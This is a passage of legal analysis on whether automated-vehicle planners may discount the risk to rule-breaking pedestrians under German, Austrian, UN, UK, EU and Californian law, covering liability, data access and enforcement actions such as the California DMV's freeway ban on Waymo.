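Section 3(2a) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help. DGUV's *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen* reports a 1993 judgment that drivers who pass a warning sign for children must expect a child to step out suddenly, in principle at any time of day.

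Austrian law is stricter still. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1970) held that nobody may rely on children to obey traffic rules, and that a driver approaching children at the roadside must slow almost to walking pace. The court later allowed an exception if the circumstances reliably show that the child will behave correctly (OGH, 1980).

A planner could follow these rules by including the road in a child's reachable set even when the child isn't allowed to cross. Since current systems can't reliably detect age, it would have to do the same for anyone who might be a child. The responsibility factor would then rarely apply to small pedestrians, because the set would include almost everywhere they could go.

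### Rules for the vehicle itself

Liability rules apply after a crash, but Germany also regulates what a self-driving vehicle's software must do. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, last amended in May 2026) requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. Under section 1e, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

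The Act doesn't define personal characteristics, but bidt, a Bavarian research institute, mentions age as an example. Crossing on red is an action, so a discount for it probably doesn't violate this ban. The discount is harder to reconcile with the duty to prevent and reduce harm. In the shuttle example, it made a collision ten times as likely, and the only benefit was less delay and discomfort for the passengers. A discount limited to unavoidable choices between people would be easier to defend, but section 1e doesn't expressly permit one.

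The same section restricts how a planner may trade one traffic rule against another. If a vehicle can only continue by breaking traffic law, it must be able to stop in a safe place and turn on its hazard lights. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person who monitors it from outside and can approve the manoeuvre. A planner that crossed a solid line to pass a broken-down vehicle because progress ranked above lane-keeping would bypass this procedure, unless traffic law made an exception. The vehicle also must not carry out a manoeuvre chosen by the supervisor if it would endanger anyone, including someone who is breaking traffic rules.

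The ninth rule of the German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines, which are not binding law, prohibits people involved in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who are not involved. This protects a bystander on the pavement from a car that swerves to avoid a careless pedestrian. It does not imply that the careless pedestrian's risk counts for less when there is no bystander. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries.

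UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, leaves even less room for a discount. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. The system may only operate on roads where pedestrians are prohibited, so the pedestrian requirement protects people who are breaking the law. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems. The draft relies more on the manufacturer's own evidence of safety and less on fixed tests.

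In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver doesn't brake more gently because a pedestrian has crossed on red, so a discount that made the vehicle do so would be hard to justify. The standard gives less guidance on an unavoidable choice between two people. Because it concerns the general level of safety, a manufacturer might also argue that a vehicle with a discount was still safer overall than a human driver.

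### Who answers when the vehicle breaks a rule

If a self-driving vehicle in Germany runs a red light and injures someone, the keeper has to compensate them. The keeper must also maintain the vehicle and make sure somebody carries out the technical supervisor's duties. According to the Library of Congress (2021), keepers need additional liability insurance for the supervisor. The manufacturer has to assess the vehicle's risks and declare that it meets the legal requirements.

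An injured person can request data from the keeper if they need it for a claim. The Act lists what the keeper must store, including the vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and software version. The list doesn't include the costs the planner assigned to each trajectory, so the data might not show whether the planner had discounted the person's risk.

A claim against the manufacturer may provide more information. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without fault and allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. A pedestrian could argue that a car is defective if it brakes less hard for people who break rules. The directive still allows a court to reduce the pedestrian's compensation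 if the pedestrian was at fault, but not because a third person contributed to the accident.

In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised company answers to regulators for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences while the vehicle is driving itself. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

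California deals separately with violations that injure nobody. In April 2026, the California DMV announced that police could send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Police have had this power since 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Repeated or severe violations can lead to the suspension or loss of the company's permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

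The department can also restrict a whole fleet. In November 2026, it banned the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after its vehicles had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department considered the vehicles an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and it paused freeway driving in all five, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).
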